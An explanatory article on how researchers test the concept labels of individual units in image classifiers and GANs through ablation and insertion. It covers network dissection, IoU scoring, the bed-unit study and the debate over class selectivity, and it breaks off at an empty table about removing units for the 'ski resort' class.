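# Testing concept labels of neural network units by removing and inserting them in image classifiers and GANs

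## Units, concept labels and the two interventions

Neural networks that work with images consist of layers, each containing many small filters, or units. Training automatically adjusts the numbers inside all the units until the network as a whole performs well, and no one chooses what each unit responds to. Yet when researchers inspect the units of a trained network one by one, many match something familiar. One unit, for example, is active on trees across many photographs, so it is natural to call it a tree unit.

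A label like that describes when the unit is active, but not what effect, if any, its activity has later in the network. Since 2018 several research groups have tested such labels causally by switching units off, or forcing them on, and comparing the network's output before and after. Most of this work concerns scene classifiers, which predict the kind of place a photograph shows, and generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce new images from random numbers.

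### Units in a classifier and in a generator

Each filter in a convolutional layer is a small window of weights that slides over the layer's input. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the input values under them and adds up the products, so the sum is high where the input resembles the pattern in the weights. The grid of sums from one filter is the unit's activation map. Filters in the first layer work on pixel colours, and filters in later layers work on the previous layer's maps. This is how a unit deep in the network can come to respond to something as variable as a tree.

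In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues studied VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers. The last convolutional layer has 512 units, each of which produces a 14 × 14 map from a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. Three further layers combine these maps into a score for each of 365 scene classes, such as "ski resort" or "bedroom". The network was trained on Places365, a collection of 1.8 million photographs, each labelled with one scene class. It correctly classifies 53.3% of photographs outside the training set, compared with 0.27% for random guessing. The training labels don't name objects, so if the network has a unit that responds to trees, it learned one because trees help to distinguish scenes.

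A GAN is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real photographs, and training adjusts the generator's weights to make that harder. The experiments on units involve only the generator. In the Progressive GAN that Bau and colleagues examined, the generator turns a vector of 512 random numbers into an image of 256 × 256 pixels through 15 convolutional layers. Early layers have maps of only 4 × 4 positions, and the resolution doubles from one group of layers to the next. Layer4 has 512 units, each with a map of 8 × 8 positions.

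*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) splits the generator into two parts at a chosen layer. The first part, h, takes the random vector z and computes r = h(z), where r is all the activation maps at that layer. The second part, f, computes the image x = f(r). Since f computes the image from r alone, r must contain everything that determines whether and where the image shows a tree. The tree could still depend mainly on a few units or a little on all of them.

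### How network dissection assigns a label

The standard way of labelling units dates from 2017. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues treated each unit as a crude program for outlining one concept and checked which concept it outlined best. To supply the outlines, they assembled Broden, a collection of images annotated for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. The 2020 experiments replaced these annotations with a segmenter, a separate network that marks which pixels show which concept, and scored each unit against 1,825 concepts. A GAN needs some such substitute because nobody has annotated the images it has just generated.

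In its 2020 form the procedure runs as follows.

1. Pass a large set of images through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the level that the unit exceeds at only 1% of all positions across all images. This level is the unit's threshold.
3. Enlarge each coarse map to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills the new positions with blends of the neighbouring values, and mark the pixels where the enlarged map exceeds the threshold.
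4. Compare the marked pixels with the pixels that show a given concept, and compute the overlap.
5. Repeat the comparison for every concept and give the unit the name of the best match.

The overlap measure in step 4 is intersection over union, or IoU. With M for the pixels where unit u is above its threshold and L for the pixels that show concept c,

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\text{number of pixels in both } M \text{ and } L}{\text{number of pixels in } M \text{ or } L \text{ or both}}$$

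where both counts run over the entire set of images, not over one image at a time.

In an invented example, a dataset has 1,000 images of 100 × 100 pixels, or ten million pixels in all. The 1% threshold leaves the unit active on 100,000 of them. Trees cover 500,000 pixels, and 60,000 of the unit's active pixels lie on trees. The union is 100,000 + 500,000 − 60,000 = 540,000 pixels, so the IoU is 60,000 / 540,000, or about 0.11. The score is low, even though 60% of the unit's active area is on trees, partly because the threshold limits how much area the unit can cover. Even a unit active only on trees would score just 100,000 / 500,000 = 0.20. A unit whose active pixels fell at random would score about 0.008.

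This is why the usual cut-off for labelling a unit is so low. In 2017 Bau and colleagues required an IoU above 0.04, and the 2020 study kept that figure. *GAN Dissection* required an IoU above 0.05 and a pixel accuracy above 0.75. The cut-off is a convention. According to the 2017 paper, changing it affects how many units count as detectors but not how the networks rank. It is also lenient. In the invented example, about 23,000 of the 100,000 active pixels would have to lie on trees to reach 0.04, so a unit could be labelled "tree" with three quarters of its active area elsewhere, provided that no other concept fitted better.

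A unit with a low IoU can still be a good detector. Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 carries the label "airplane" with an IoU of 9.0%. Bau and colleagues tested whether the unit's peak activation alone could separate airliners and warplanes from everything else in ImageNet, a separate collection of photographs with object labels. A threshold on the peak activation did so with 85.6% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The layer's 512 units matched 51 object classes, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

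Thresholds differ between papers, so comparing IoU values across papers requires care. The 2017 work used the top 0.5% of activations. *GAN Dissection* chose, for each pair of unit and concept, the threshold that made the thresholded map most informative about the segmentation. With a threshold chosen this way, a unit in a generator of dining rooms matched "table" with an IoU of 0.34.

Scores simpler than IoU can favour labels that are too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a unit that is active only on pets, and a test set of six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If the score is the share of activating images that show the concept, "pet" gets a perfect score, but so does "animal", which is too broad. If the score is the share of images with the concept that activate the unit, "dog" and "cat" also get a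 perfect score, though both are too narrow. IoU gives 1 to "pet", 0.67 to "dog", 0.5 to "animal" and 0.33 to "cat". In their wider comparison of 18 scores, IoU was among the five that passed two basic checks for this kind of bias. They stress that passing is only a minimum requirement.

People mostly agree with the automatic labels for units in later layers. Bau and colleagues showed raters the image patches that most strongly activated each unit in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older and smaller classifier. The raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by other people.

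The same paper reports an experiment that matters for any later causal test. The researchers rotated the coordinates of that AlexNet layer, replacing its 256 units with 256 random mixtures of them. The mixtures carry the same information, and the network gives the same answers if the next layer undoes the rotation, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. In an extended version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) retrained the top layers on rotated and unrotated maps and got accuracies of 51.7% and 51.9%.

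The result makes single units worth labelling, because concepts match them far better than they match arbitrary combinations of units. It also means that two networks with identical behaviour can have very different sets of labels, so the labels alone cannot explain how a network arrives at its output.

### Ablation and insertion

To find out what a unit does, one has to change only that unit. Ablation replaces a unit's activation with a fixed value, usually zero, and runs the rest of the network as before. Bau and colleagues ablated units in VGG-16 without retraining the network afterwards, so the remaining units could not adapt to the change.

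Insertion instead forces the activation to a high value, which the two main papers defined differently. *GAN Dissection* used the unit's average activation at places where the generated image shows the concept. To insert doors, for example, the experimenter sets each chosen unit to its average activation where doors appear. The 2020 study used the unit's own top-1% threshold.

Both interventions can act on the whole map or on chosen positions, which makes it possible to remove or add something in one part of an image. If U is the set of units and P the set of positions, Bau and colleagues split r into the part at U and P, which they control, and everything else:

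- original image: x = f(r at U and P, everything else)
- after ablation: x_a = f(0, everything else)
- after insertion: x_i = f(k, everything else), with k for the forced high value

Both images come from the same random vector z, so any difference between them is due to the intervention. The units' average causal effect on a concept is the amount of that concept in x_i, the image with the units inserted, minus the amount in x_a, the image with them removed, averaged over many such pairs.

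### A perfect label without any effect

Why go to this trouble if a unit already matches trees well? A toy network makes the reason plain. It has two units and one output, a score for the class "park". Unit A has the value 1 at every pixel that shows a tree and 0 everywhere else. Unit B does the same for grass. The network averages each map over the image and computes

score = 0 × (average of A) + 2 × (average of B).

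A photograph that is 60% trees and 30% grass gets a score of 0.6. Unit A outlines every tree exactly, so network dissection gives it an IoU of 1 for "tree", the highest possible value. But the unit's outgoing weight is zero, so ablating it or forcing it to 1 everywhere doesn't change the score for this photograph or any other. This can't be seen from the IoU, which is calculated from activations and segmentations without using the weights that come after the unit.

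A generator can also contain a unit whose activation map matches the trees in an image perfectly but which plays no part in drawing them. This can happen because the earlier layers feed many units at once, so the signal that activates the units that draw a tree can also activate one that doesn't.

Real networks seldom have weights of exactly zero, but something close to the toy case does occur. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that single units differ widely in how much their removal harms a classifier's performance. Some matter for most classes, others matter for only a few, and some "turned out to be not important at all". However, finding no effect from removing a unit does not prove that it does nothing, because other units may perform the same function.

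A generator can also produce a concept while the unit labeled for it is inactive. Unit 314 in a Progressive GAN that generates kitchens has a label for parts of windows, and its peak activation predicts with 78.2% accuracy whether the image will contain a large window. But Bau and colleagues also found images with large windows in which the unit was inactive, so something else must have produced those windows.

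Oikarinen and colleagues split a network at the unit into two functions. The first maps the input to the unit's activation, and the second maps that activation, together with all the other units, to the output. A description of the first function can be entirely correct and give no information about the second. They treat explaining the two functions as separate problems that may need separate methods, and argue that an ideal explanation would cover both, with a different description for each if necessary.

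### Opposite directions of cause

This split has different consequences for the two kinds of network because the labelled object appears in a classifier's input but in a generator's output. In a classifier, a tree in the photograph activates the unit, and that activation contributes to the predicted scene class. In a generator, the unit activates before the tree is drawn. Bau and colleagues give the example of unit 381 in the kitchen generator, which is active where the image shows lamp shades. The unit is part of the computation that renders the lamp shades. It cannot be detecting them, because the image does not exist yet when the unit activates.

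Network dissection uses the same formula to measure the overlap between a unit's activation map and a segmented image, whether the image is a classifier's input or a generator's output. For a classifier, the label "tree unit" means that trees activate the unit. For a generator, the same label suggests that the unit's activity produces trees, but the overlap alone is no evidence that causation runs in that direction.

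In a generator, the interventions test a unit's concept label directly. Bau and colleagues say that a set of units causes an object if the object appears after insertion and disappears after ablation. If the label "tree" is correct, ablation should reduce the tree pixels in the image and leave buildings and sky mostly unchanged, and insertion should produce trees where there were none. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen units is a sensible control, because a sufficiently damaged generator would lose its trees along with everything else. The two interventions can give different results if several units each produce trees, since removing one may change little even though forcing it on adds a tree.

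Bau and colleagues found that objects tend to depend on more than one unit, so they mostly intervened on sets of 20. Because dissection labels each unit individually, a successful intervention on a set is weaker evidence for each label. The experiment shows that 20 units together control trees, but a few of them may have no effect.

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, a critique of how researchers interpret networks, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) single out *GAN Dissection* as a good example of a causal hypothesis. The hypothesis predicts that changing particular units will change a particular feature of the image, and an experiment could show that prediction to be false. They think it would have been a weaker result to show only that some units correlate with windows or people.

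Ablation tests a unit's label less directly in a classifier, which outputs scores for kinds of place rather than an image containing trees. Ablating a unit shows how it affects those scores, but its label describes what in the photograph activates it. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), a paper on checking unit labels, raises this objection to earlier work, arguing that setting a unit to zero measures its importance for the network's performance and cannot establish whether it encodes the labelled concept. Testing that requires changing the photograph. *LINE* (2026), which presents a method for describing units in words, uses an image-editing model to remove the labelled object from a scene while keeping the rest. If the label is right, the unit's activation should then fall.

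Ablation is still useful in a classifier because it can show whether the network uses a tree unit, and a unit it never uses would be of little interest. Overall accuracy is too coarse a measure for this test. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing one unit hardly changes overall accuracy but greatly reduces accuracy on a subset of classes. If the label is right and the network relies on the unit, ablation should hurt the recognition of forests and orchards but not of corridors. Leavitt and Morcos would also require the loss on images that contain the feature to be proportional to how selectively the unit responds to it.

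Even if removing a unit labeled "tree" reduced accuracy only on the scene classes that the label predicts, other labels could still fit. A unit that detects green, leafy texture would produce nearly the same pattern of losses, and it would also stop responding when an editor removed the tree from a photograph. Separating the two labels would require photographs with foliage but no trees, such as a scene with a hedge in place of an oak.

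## Removing single units from a scene classifier: the bed unit and the dispute over selectivity

In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed units one at a time from several classifiers and found that units responding mainly to one class of image were no more important than the rest. Later that year, Bolei Zhou and three colleagues reported in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that removing a single bed unit from a scene classifier seriously damaged its recognition of bedrooms. The two sets of measurements are compatible, but the groups disagreed about which losses in accuracy to count and how well a unit's selectivity predicts its effect.

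### Selective units and the network as a whole

Morcos and colleagues first asked why some networks perform well on new images while others only memorise their training set. They expected a memorising network to depend more on individual units, because storing every answer separately takes up more of its capacity. To force networks to memorise, they shuffled some of the labels in the training data. As they switched off more units, accuracy fell faster in the networks that had memorised. They also compared 200 networks that shared one design and one set of correctly labelled images. The five that did best on new images lost accuracy more slowly as units were switched off than the five that did worst.

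If good networks depend little on any one unit, they may have little use for units devoted to a single class. Morcos and colleagues tested this with three networks: a small fully connected network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits; a network with 11 convolutional layers that sorted the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes; and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They set each unit to zero over its whole map and recorded how much the loss on test images rose. The loss is an error score, averaged over all images, that also reflects the network's confidence in the right answer. They also tried setting units to their average activation, which did more damage.

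They compared this damage with the unit's class selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's mean activation on its preferred class and $\mu_{-max}$ is its mean activation across all other classes. A unit that averages 3.0 on bedrooms and 0.2 on the other classes scores 2.8 / 3.2, or about 0.88. The score is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that is active on only one class.

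The score also depends on the number of classes. A unit that is equally active on two of ten classes and silent on the rest scores 0.80, while one that is equally active on ten of 365 classes and silent on the rest scores 0.95. A unit that responds to beds in many kinds of room can therefore look highly class-selective without detecting any one class.

In the MNIST network, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage caused by removing it, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones. Most of the negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relation. Morcos and colleagues got similar results when they replaced selectivity with mutual information, which also counts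 information a unit carries about many classes.

They concluded that highly selective units "may actually be harmful to network performance", and that explaining a network through its most selective units, or through the images that best activate single units, may be misleading. Part of their evidence was that batch normalization, a common training step that rescales each unit's activations, made networks more robust to ablation and their units less selective.

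The ablations don't support the word "harmful." If removing a unit changes little, the network doesn't need that unit, at least while the other units remain, but removing a harmful unit would improve the network. The evidence from batch normalization is also indirect, because batch normalization changes much else about training. Morcos and colleagues also noted that they had measured selectivity for classes but not for features such as beds or wheels. They left open whether their result would hold for such features, which matters a great deal for concept labels.

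Comparing units in different layers creates another difficulty. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) ranked the units of two layers together by selectivity. Removing the least selective units first did more harm than removing the most selective first, in line with Morcos and colleagues. But first-layer units respond to general features, which the second layer combines into class-specific ones. The first-layer units therefore rank low and are removed early, leaving the second layer with nothing to combine. The paper concludes that removing units from several layers together cannot show whether selectivity indicates importance. Morcos and colleagues partly avoided this problem by also calculating correlations within single layers.

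### The bed unit

Zhou and colleagues agreed that removing one unit hardly affects a classifier as a whole, but they asked how it affects each class. They trained AlexNet and the deeper, 18-layer ResNet18 on ImageNet's 1,000 object classes and on Places' 365 scene classes. They ablated each unit by setting its weights and bias to zero, and ran the network on photographs outside the training set.

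They measured the damage in two ways. The overall accuracy drop is the accuracy lost over all test images. The class accuracy drop is the accuracy lost on images of one class, so each ablation gives 365 class drops on Places and 1,000 on ImageNet. To compare units, they used each unit's largest class drop, called the max class accuracy drop.

Unit 115 in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places is the bed unit. The photographs that activate it most strongly show beds, and its activation is highest on the beds. Removing it reduced overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%. Accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on "youth hostel" and by 15 on "bedroom".

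Other units had similar effects when removed. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points and also hurt "fountain" and "hot spring". In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a unit that responds to trade signs on a white background mattered most for ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer of the Places network, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

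Removing the sign unit gives better evidence for its concept label than removing the waterfall unit does. "Waterfall" is the name of a class as well as a concept, so removing a unit that only added to that class's score would lower accuracy in much the same way. Ambulances and pop bottles have little in common except lettering on a plain surface, and the label "sign" explains why removing the unit lowers accuracy on both. The evidence from the bed unit falls between the two, because youth hostels and bedrooms share walls, lamps and indoor light as well as beds.

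Zhou and colleagues judged by eye that the damaged classes matched what the units respond to, after seeing which classes had lost accuracy. This leaves room for generous interpretation. Someone who knows that a unit responds to beds will find damage to "youth hostel" plausible, but would probably have found damage to "hospital room" just as plausible. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, also note that the class damaged by removing a unit is not always the one for which the unit is most selective. This is a problem for treating the preferred class as the unit's function, but less of a problem for a concept label, since a bed unit can be most active on one kind of room and most needed for another.

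### Why an average over 365 classes hides the damage

The Places test set has 200 photographs for each of its 365 classes, or 73,000 in all. Because every class has the same number of images, the overall accuracy drop is the plain average of the class accuracy drops:

$$\text{overall drop} = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_{365}}{365}$$

A drop of 23 points for "youth hostel" means that the network misclassifies 46 more of the 200 photographs in that class. The drop of 15 points for "bedroom" means 30 more. Together the two classes contribute (23 + 15) / 365, or about 0.10 of a point, to the drop in overall accuracy. The 50 points lost on waterfalls contribute 0.14. If accuracy on one class fell from 100% to zero, overall accuracy would change by only 0.27 of a point.

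The same arithmetic helps to explain why selective units can look unimportant in an overall ranking. If removing a unit lowered accuracy by half a point in every class, the change would be barely noticeable in any one class, but the overall drop would be 0.5 points, more than three times the contribution of the waterfall class. Ranking units by overall damage therefore tends to place those with small effects on many classes above those with large effects on a few. The negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network need not mean that selective units do nothing, although averaging over only ten classes dilutes their effects much less.

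Taking the largest of 365 accuracy drops biases the result upward. Suppose that removing a unit changed the network's answers for eight photographs in every class, and that each change was equally likely to correct a mistake or introduce one. Overall accuracy would stay about the same. But the probability that all eight changes in a class would introduce mistakes is 1 in 256, so this would probably happen in one or two of the 365 classes, lowering their accuracy by 4 points. A unit with no special role can therefore show a max class accuracy drop of a few points by chance. Drops of 23 and 50 points are far too large to explain this way.

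Accuracy on a single class can also mislead. In *Quantitative Effectiveness Assessment and Role Categorization of Individual Units*, Zhao and Zhang (2021) ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 by importance for one ImageNet class. Removing the top 17 units reduced accuracy on that class to 0.09. Removing the lowest-ranked units instead raised it from 0.58 to 0.92, by which point 96% of the units were gone. A network with about 20 units left in that layer can hardly have become better at recognising the class. It more probably assigned the class to almost every image, which doesn't lower class accuracy because that measure counts only images that belong to the class.

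Removing the bed unit might similarly make the network less likely to classify any photograph as a bedroom, whether or not it shows one. Comparing how many photographs the network wrongly classifies as bedrooms before and after ablation would distinguish this from a real loss of ability to recognise bedrooms. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), a later study that removes groups of units, at least reports both the drop in accuracy and the range of drops across classes.

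### Random units and random directions as controls

Zhou and colleagues first tested whether a large loss of accuracy on one class depends on which units are removed. They removed units one at a time from the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places. At each step they chose the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class, with the earlier units still removed. Averaged over the classes, removing five units chosen this way lowered accuracy on the target class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units barely changed it.

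The comparison rules out general damage as the explanation, but it makes the chosen units look somewhat more important than they are. The paper does not describe checking the choice on a second set of photographs, so some of the loss may be specific to the photographs used to choose the units.

Zhou and colleagues' other control tests whether single units are special by adapting the random rotation from *Network Dissection* to ablation. They rotated the layer's activations, set one rotated coordinate to zero, and rotated everything back.

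At a given position, write r for the vector of activations of all the units in the layer. The two interventions are then

- removing unit u: r becomes r − (r · e) e, where e has a 1 for unit u and a 0 for every other unit
- removing a random direction: r becomes r − (r · q) q, where q is a random vector of length 1.

With 256 units, a typical entry of q is about 1/16 in size, so removing a random direction changes every unit a little, whereas removing a unit changes only that unit. A rotation preserves the total squared activation, so removing a random direction takes away as much of it, on average, as removing a unit.

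In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and the last stage of ResNet18, removing units caused larger losses on the worst-hit class than removing random directions did. Removing units also reduced overall accuracy more, but the difference was so small that the authors had to magnify the plot's scale to show it. Choosing the worst-hit of hundreds of classes biases the measured loss upward, but this bias applies equally to random directions, so the comparison accounts for it. The concentrated damage is therefore a property of the units and doesn't come from removing just any part of the layer's activity.

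Removing a single unit does not hurt one class this much in every trained network. Zhou and colleagues trained one AlexNet with batch normalization in all five convolutional layers and another with dropout in the last convolutional layer. Dropout switches off a random selection of units, here half of them, at each training step, so the network cannot learn to depend on any particular unit. Both networks had smaller drops in accuracy on the worst-hit class, and the reduction was large with dropout. Dropout also left many fewer units in the layer that matched a concept under network dissection. The network with dropout was 2% less accurate, while batch normalization left accuracy about the same.

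Morcos and colleagues had argued that a network can become robust to dropout by copying the same information into several units. That would explain the smaller drops, because the other copies would remain after an ablation. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the layer before the one with dropout also changed, and its units became more important for particular classes. Training methods can therefore move class-specific information between layers as well as spread it across units.

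### Predicting the damaged class from the labels

The paper's most direct test of labels uses a statistical model instead of judging matches by eye. Zhou and colleagues trained five copies of AlexNet on Places from different random starting weights. For every unit in the last convolutional layer, they found the class that its removal damaged most. They then trained a logistic regression on the units of three copies to predict this class from a unit's IoU with each of 1,198 concepts, and tested it on the units of the other two copies.

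The model's prediction was correct for 38.67% of the units, compared with 0.27% expected from random guessing among 365 classes. Always predicting the class that most often suffers the most damage would do better than random guessing, though the paper gives no figure for this strategy. The scoring is also strict, since a prediction of "bedroom" counts as wrong if removing a bed unit damages "youth hostel" most.

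The overlap between a unit's activity and segmented concepts thus helps predict the effect of removing the unit, even in a network that the model was not trained on. This is stronger evidence for the labels than a list of striking examples, but it supports them only loosely, because the model used the overlap with all the concepts at once. A unit labelled "bed" may also overlap with pillows, lamps and curtains, and any of these could have helped to identify the class.

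Zhou and colleagues ran the same test with class selectivity, which scored 38.08%, and with class correlation, which scored 38.28%. Class correlation measures how closely a unit's activation follows the predicted probability of each class. They describe concept overlap as the best of the three measures, but two copies of the layer have only 512 units in total, and concept overlap gave 198 correct answers, against 195 for class selectivity and 196 for class correlation. A difference of two or three units is too small to justify preferring one measure.

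### Reversed signs and a weak correlation

The correlations in the paper are easy to misread because its plots record drops as negative numbers, which reverses the usual signs.

| Compared with class selectivity | Printed correlation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy drop | positive | more selective units cost the network less overall |
| Max class accuracy drop | negative | more selective units cost their worst-hit class more |

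The first row matches the finding of Morcos and colleagues, and the second is new. Concept IoU follows the same pattern, but it is less strongly related to the largest class drop than class selectivity is. Zhou and colleagues infer that concept units contribute to many classes, as one would expect of a bed detector. The sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights predicted both kinds of damage.

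Zhou and colleagues had called selectivity a good predictor of a unit's importance to individual classes. Barrett and Morcos, who co-wrote the original paper, replied with Macke in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review of methods shared by neuroscience and machine learning. They give the correlation between selectivity and the largest class drop as about −0.22, which they call significant but relatively weak. A correlation of that size means that selectivity accounts for about 5% of the variation between units in the ranking by damage. Some highly selective units were critical for individual classes, they write, "whereas many were unimportant".

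The sceptics have the stronger case on the size of the damage, because a correlation of 0.22 is too weak to predict much about any particular unit. But a unit's activity profile is a fairly good guide to which class will suffer when the unit is removed, since that prediction succeeded for more than a third of the units.

Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, found evidence for both sides of the dispute in the same networks. They deleted units one at a time from the two fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG-19, each with 4,096 units that produce a single value instead of a map. In the first layer, the correlation between selectivity and the rise in overall loss was −0.43 in AlexNet and −0.32 in VGG-19. A positive correlation would mean that selective units matter more. In the second layer, the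 correlation was close to −0.1 in both networks.

They then examined 597 AlexNet units that were more selective than the median and whose deletion had slightly improved the network's overall performance. Deleting one of these units typically worsened performance on the unit's own category and improved it on the others. The way they chose the units almost guarantees the improvement on the others, since one category among 1,000 contributes little to the total. The loss on the unit's own category is the real finding because the selection doesn't explain it. A unit can therefore look useless or even harmful on average and still help with the images it responds to.

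Kanda and colleagues made the task easier than usual by keeping only the five images, out of 50 in each category, that the network recognised best. Deleting single units also had tiny effects. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) cites both results of 2018, one as showing that selectivity doesn't predict a unit's contribution and the other as showing that particular classes depend on a few units.

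### Reducing selectivity during training

Leavitt and Morcos argued that ablation cannot show whether a network needed selective units in the first place, which they considered the most interesting question about selectivity, because it removes a unit from a network that developed with that unit in place. They also pointed out that redundancy between units can hide the effect of removing any one of them.

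Their alternative was to change how selective the units become. Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the loss that training minimises:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \times \text{mean selectivity}$$

The mean weights all convolutional layers equally. When α is negative, selectivity increases the loss, so training reduces selectivity. A positive α has the opposite effect. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

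| Network and data | Mean selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | rose from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | divided by about 2.5 | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | divided by about 20 | fell by about 2% |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | divided by 5 | fell by 0.5% |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | divided by 10 | fell by about 1% |

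A selectivity of 0.35 means that a unit responds about 2.1 times as strongly to its preferred class as to the others on average. The ratio is about 1.6 at a selectivity of 0.22 and about 1.3 at 0.12. The networks therefore kept their accuracy even when units responded only slightly more strongly to their preferred class than to the rest. By contrast, even the smallest increase in selectivity reduced the accuracy of ResNet18, which fell to about 25% at the strongest setting.

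A network could satisfy the penalty trivially by rotating its coordinates, so that no single unit is selective but some mixture of units still is. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching each layer for the most selective mixture. In all but the final two convolutional layers, the selectivity of the best mixture fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had reduced selectivity and not just moved it into mixtures of units. In the final two, the best mixture stayed about equally selective at every strength of the penalty, perhaps because these layers are so close to the output. The bed unit is in the last convolutional layer, where this check gives the least support to the idea that selectivity is dispensable.

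Zhou and colleagues claimed that removing a particular unit from a particular trained network harms particular classes. Leavitt and Morcos tested a different claim by training other networks, and found that these could do without much class selectivity. The original network may still rely on its bed unit, even if another network could be trained to work without one. Leavitt and Morcos also measured accuracy averaged over all classes and controlled selectivity for classes, so their results don't show what happened to units that respond to beds or wheels.

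The experiment undermines an assumption behind much work on single units, that networks perform well because they develop selective units. In a later essay, Leavitt and Morcos concluded that examining selectivity in single neurons "may be a red herring" for understanding how networks function. Their conclusion is well supported as a warning against treating selectivity as a sign of quality, but it goes too far when applied to labelled units in a particular network, because someone who wants to know why that network misclassifies bedrooms has to study the units it has.

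### When and where selective units matter

Morcos and Leavitt later helped to narrow their own conclusion in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023), a study of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on ImageNet. The researchers divided the network into four successive modules and removed units from each, either in random order or starting with the most selective. Random removal did more damage in the first three modules, but removing the most selective units first did more damage in the last.

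The bed unit's position near the output fits this pattern. It also makes sense that general features should matter most in early layers, which feed every class, and that specific ones should matter more in late layers, just before classification. Morcos and colleagues found no relation in the later layers of their networks, but they removed units one at a time, whereas Ranadive and colleagues removed them cumulatively. Cumulative removal also eliminates units that could have compensated for one another's loss.

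In the first three modules, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training data and then declined within a few more. Ranadive and colleagues applied a strong penalty on selectivity to these modules, leaving out the last module because they already considered selectivity important there. Accuracy suffered throughout training if the penalty began at the start, but if the penalty began after the first pass or later, the network did almost as well as one without it. Ranadive and colleagues describe the selective units that remain in early and middle layers as left over from a stage of training when they were useful. A unit can therefore have a clear preference that the finished network hardly uses, which is a realistic version of the toy unit with an outgoing weight of zero.

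Later experiments on other kinds of network mostly found similar damage to particular classes, though they usually changed groups of units. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that switching off 26 units specific to both classical music and jazz in an audio network harmed recognition of those genres more than switching off random units did, and improved recognition of country and pop. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports that suppressing the most face-selective tenth of units in a vision network impaired face recognition. Neither study shows how much of the damage any one unit would have caused.

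*Linking in Style* (2024) comes closer to the original design because it changes one unit of a classifier's representation at a time. It then generates an image to match the altered representation and runs the classifier on that image. Changing some units shifted the probability of a single class by more than 0.15 on average, and a few units had this effect on several classes.

How specific a unit's effect can be also depends on how many classes share the layer. *UnAct* (2026), which makes a classifier forget a class by weakening certain units, measured the ratio of the selected units' response to the class being forgotten to their response to the classes being kept. As more classes shared the same 512 units, this ratio fell from 4.38 to 3.19 and then to 2.54. At lower ratios, weakening the units removes more of the signal for the classes being kept.

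Selective units can also fail the causal test. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) studied a network that reconstructs images and identified 36 units that reliably tracked speckle, the grainy noise typical of radar images. Restoring these units' activity in noisy images did not improve the reconstruction.

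## The units behind the "ski resort" class

A class can depend on many units that each matter only a little, so removing one unit at a time, as in the test of the bed unit, may understate how much the class depends on them together. In the classifier half of their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues removed sets of units from VGG-16. They also kept a small set and removed every other unit in the layer. Their main example is the class "ski resort".

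### Removing 20 units and keeping 20 units

All the removals took place in conv5_3, the last convolutional layer. After each removal, Bau and colleagues measured how well the network could still separate ski resorts from all the other classes, using balanced accuracy:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of ski resorts accepted} + \text{share of other photographs rejected}}{2}$$

The two shares count equally, although the other classes together have 364 times as many photographs as the ski resort class. A network that either accepts or rejects every photograph as a ski resort therefore scores 50%. Equal weighting avoids a problem in Zhao and Zhang's experiment, where a network could score well on a class by assigning almost every image to it.

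Bau and colleagues ranked the units by removing each one alone and recording how far balanced accuracy for ski resorts fell on the training photographs. They then removed the top-ranked units together and measured the effect on held-out photographs, of which Places365 has 100 per class. If a unit ranked high only because of a few odd training photographs, removing it would have little effect on the held-out ones.

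| Units left in conv5_3 | Ski resort accuracy (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
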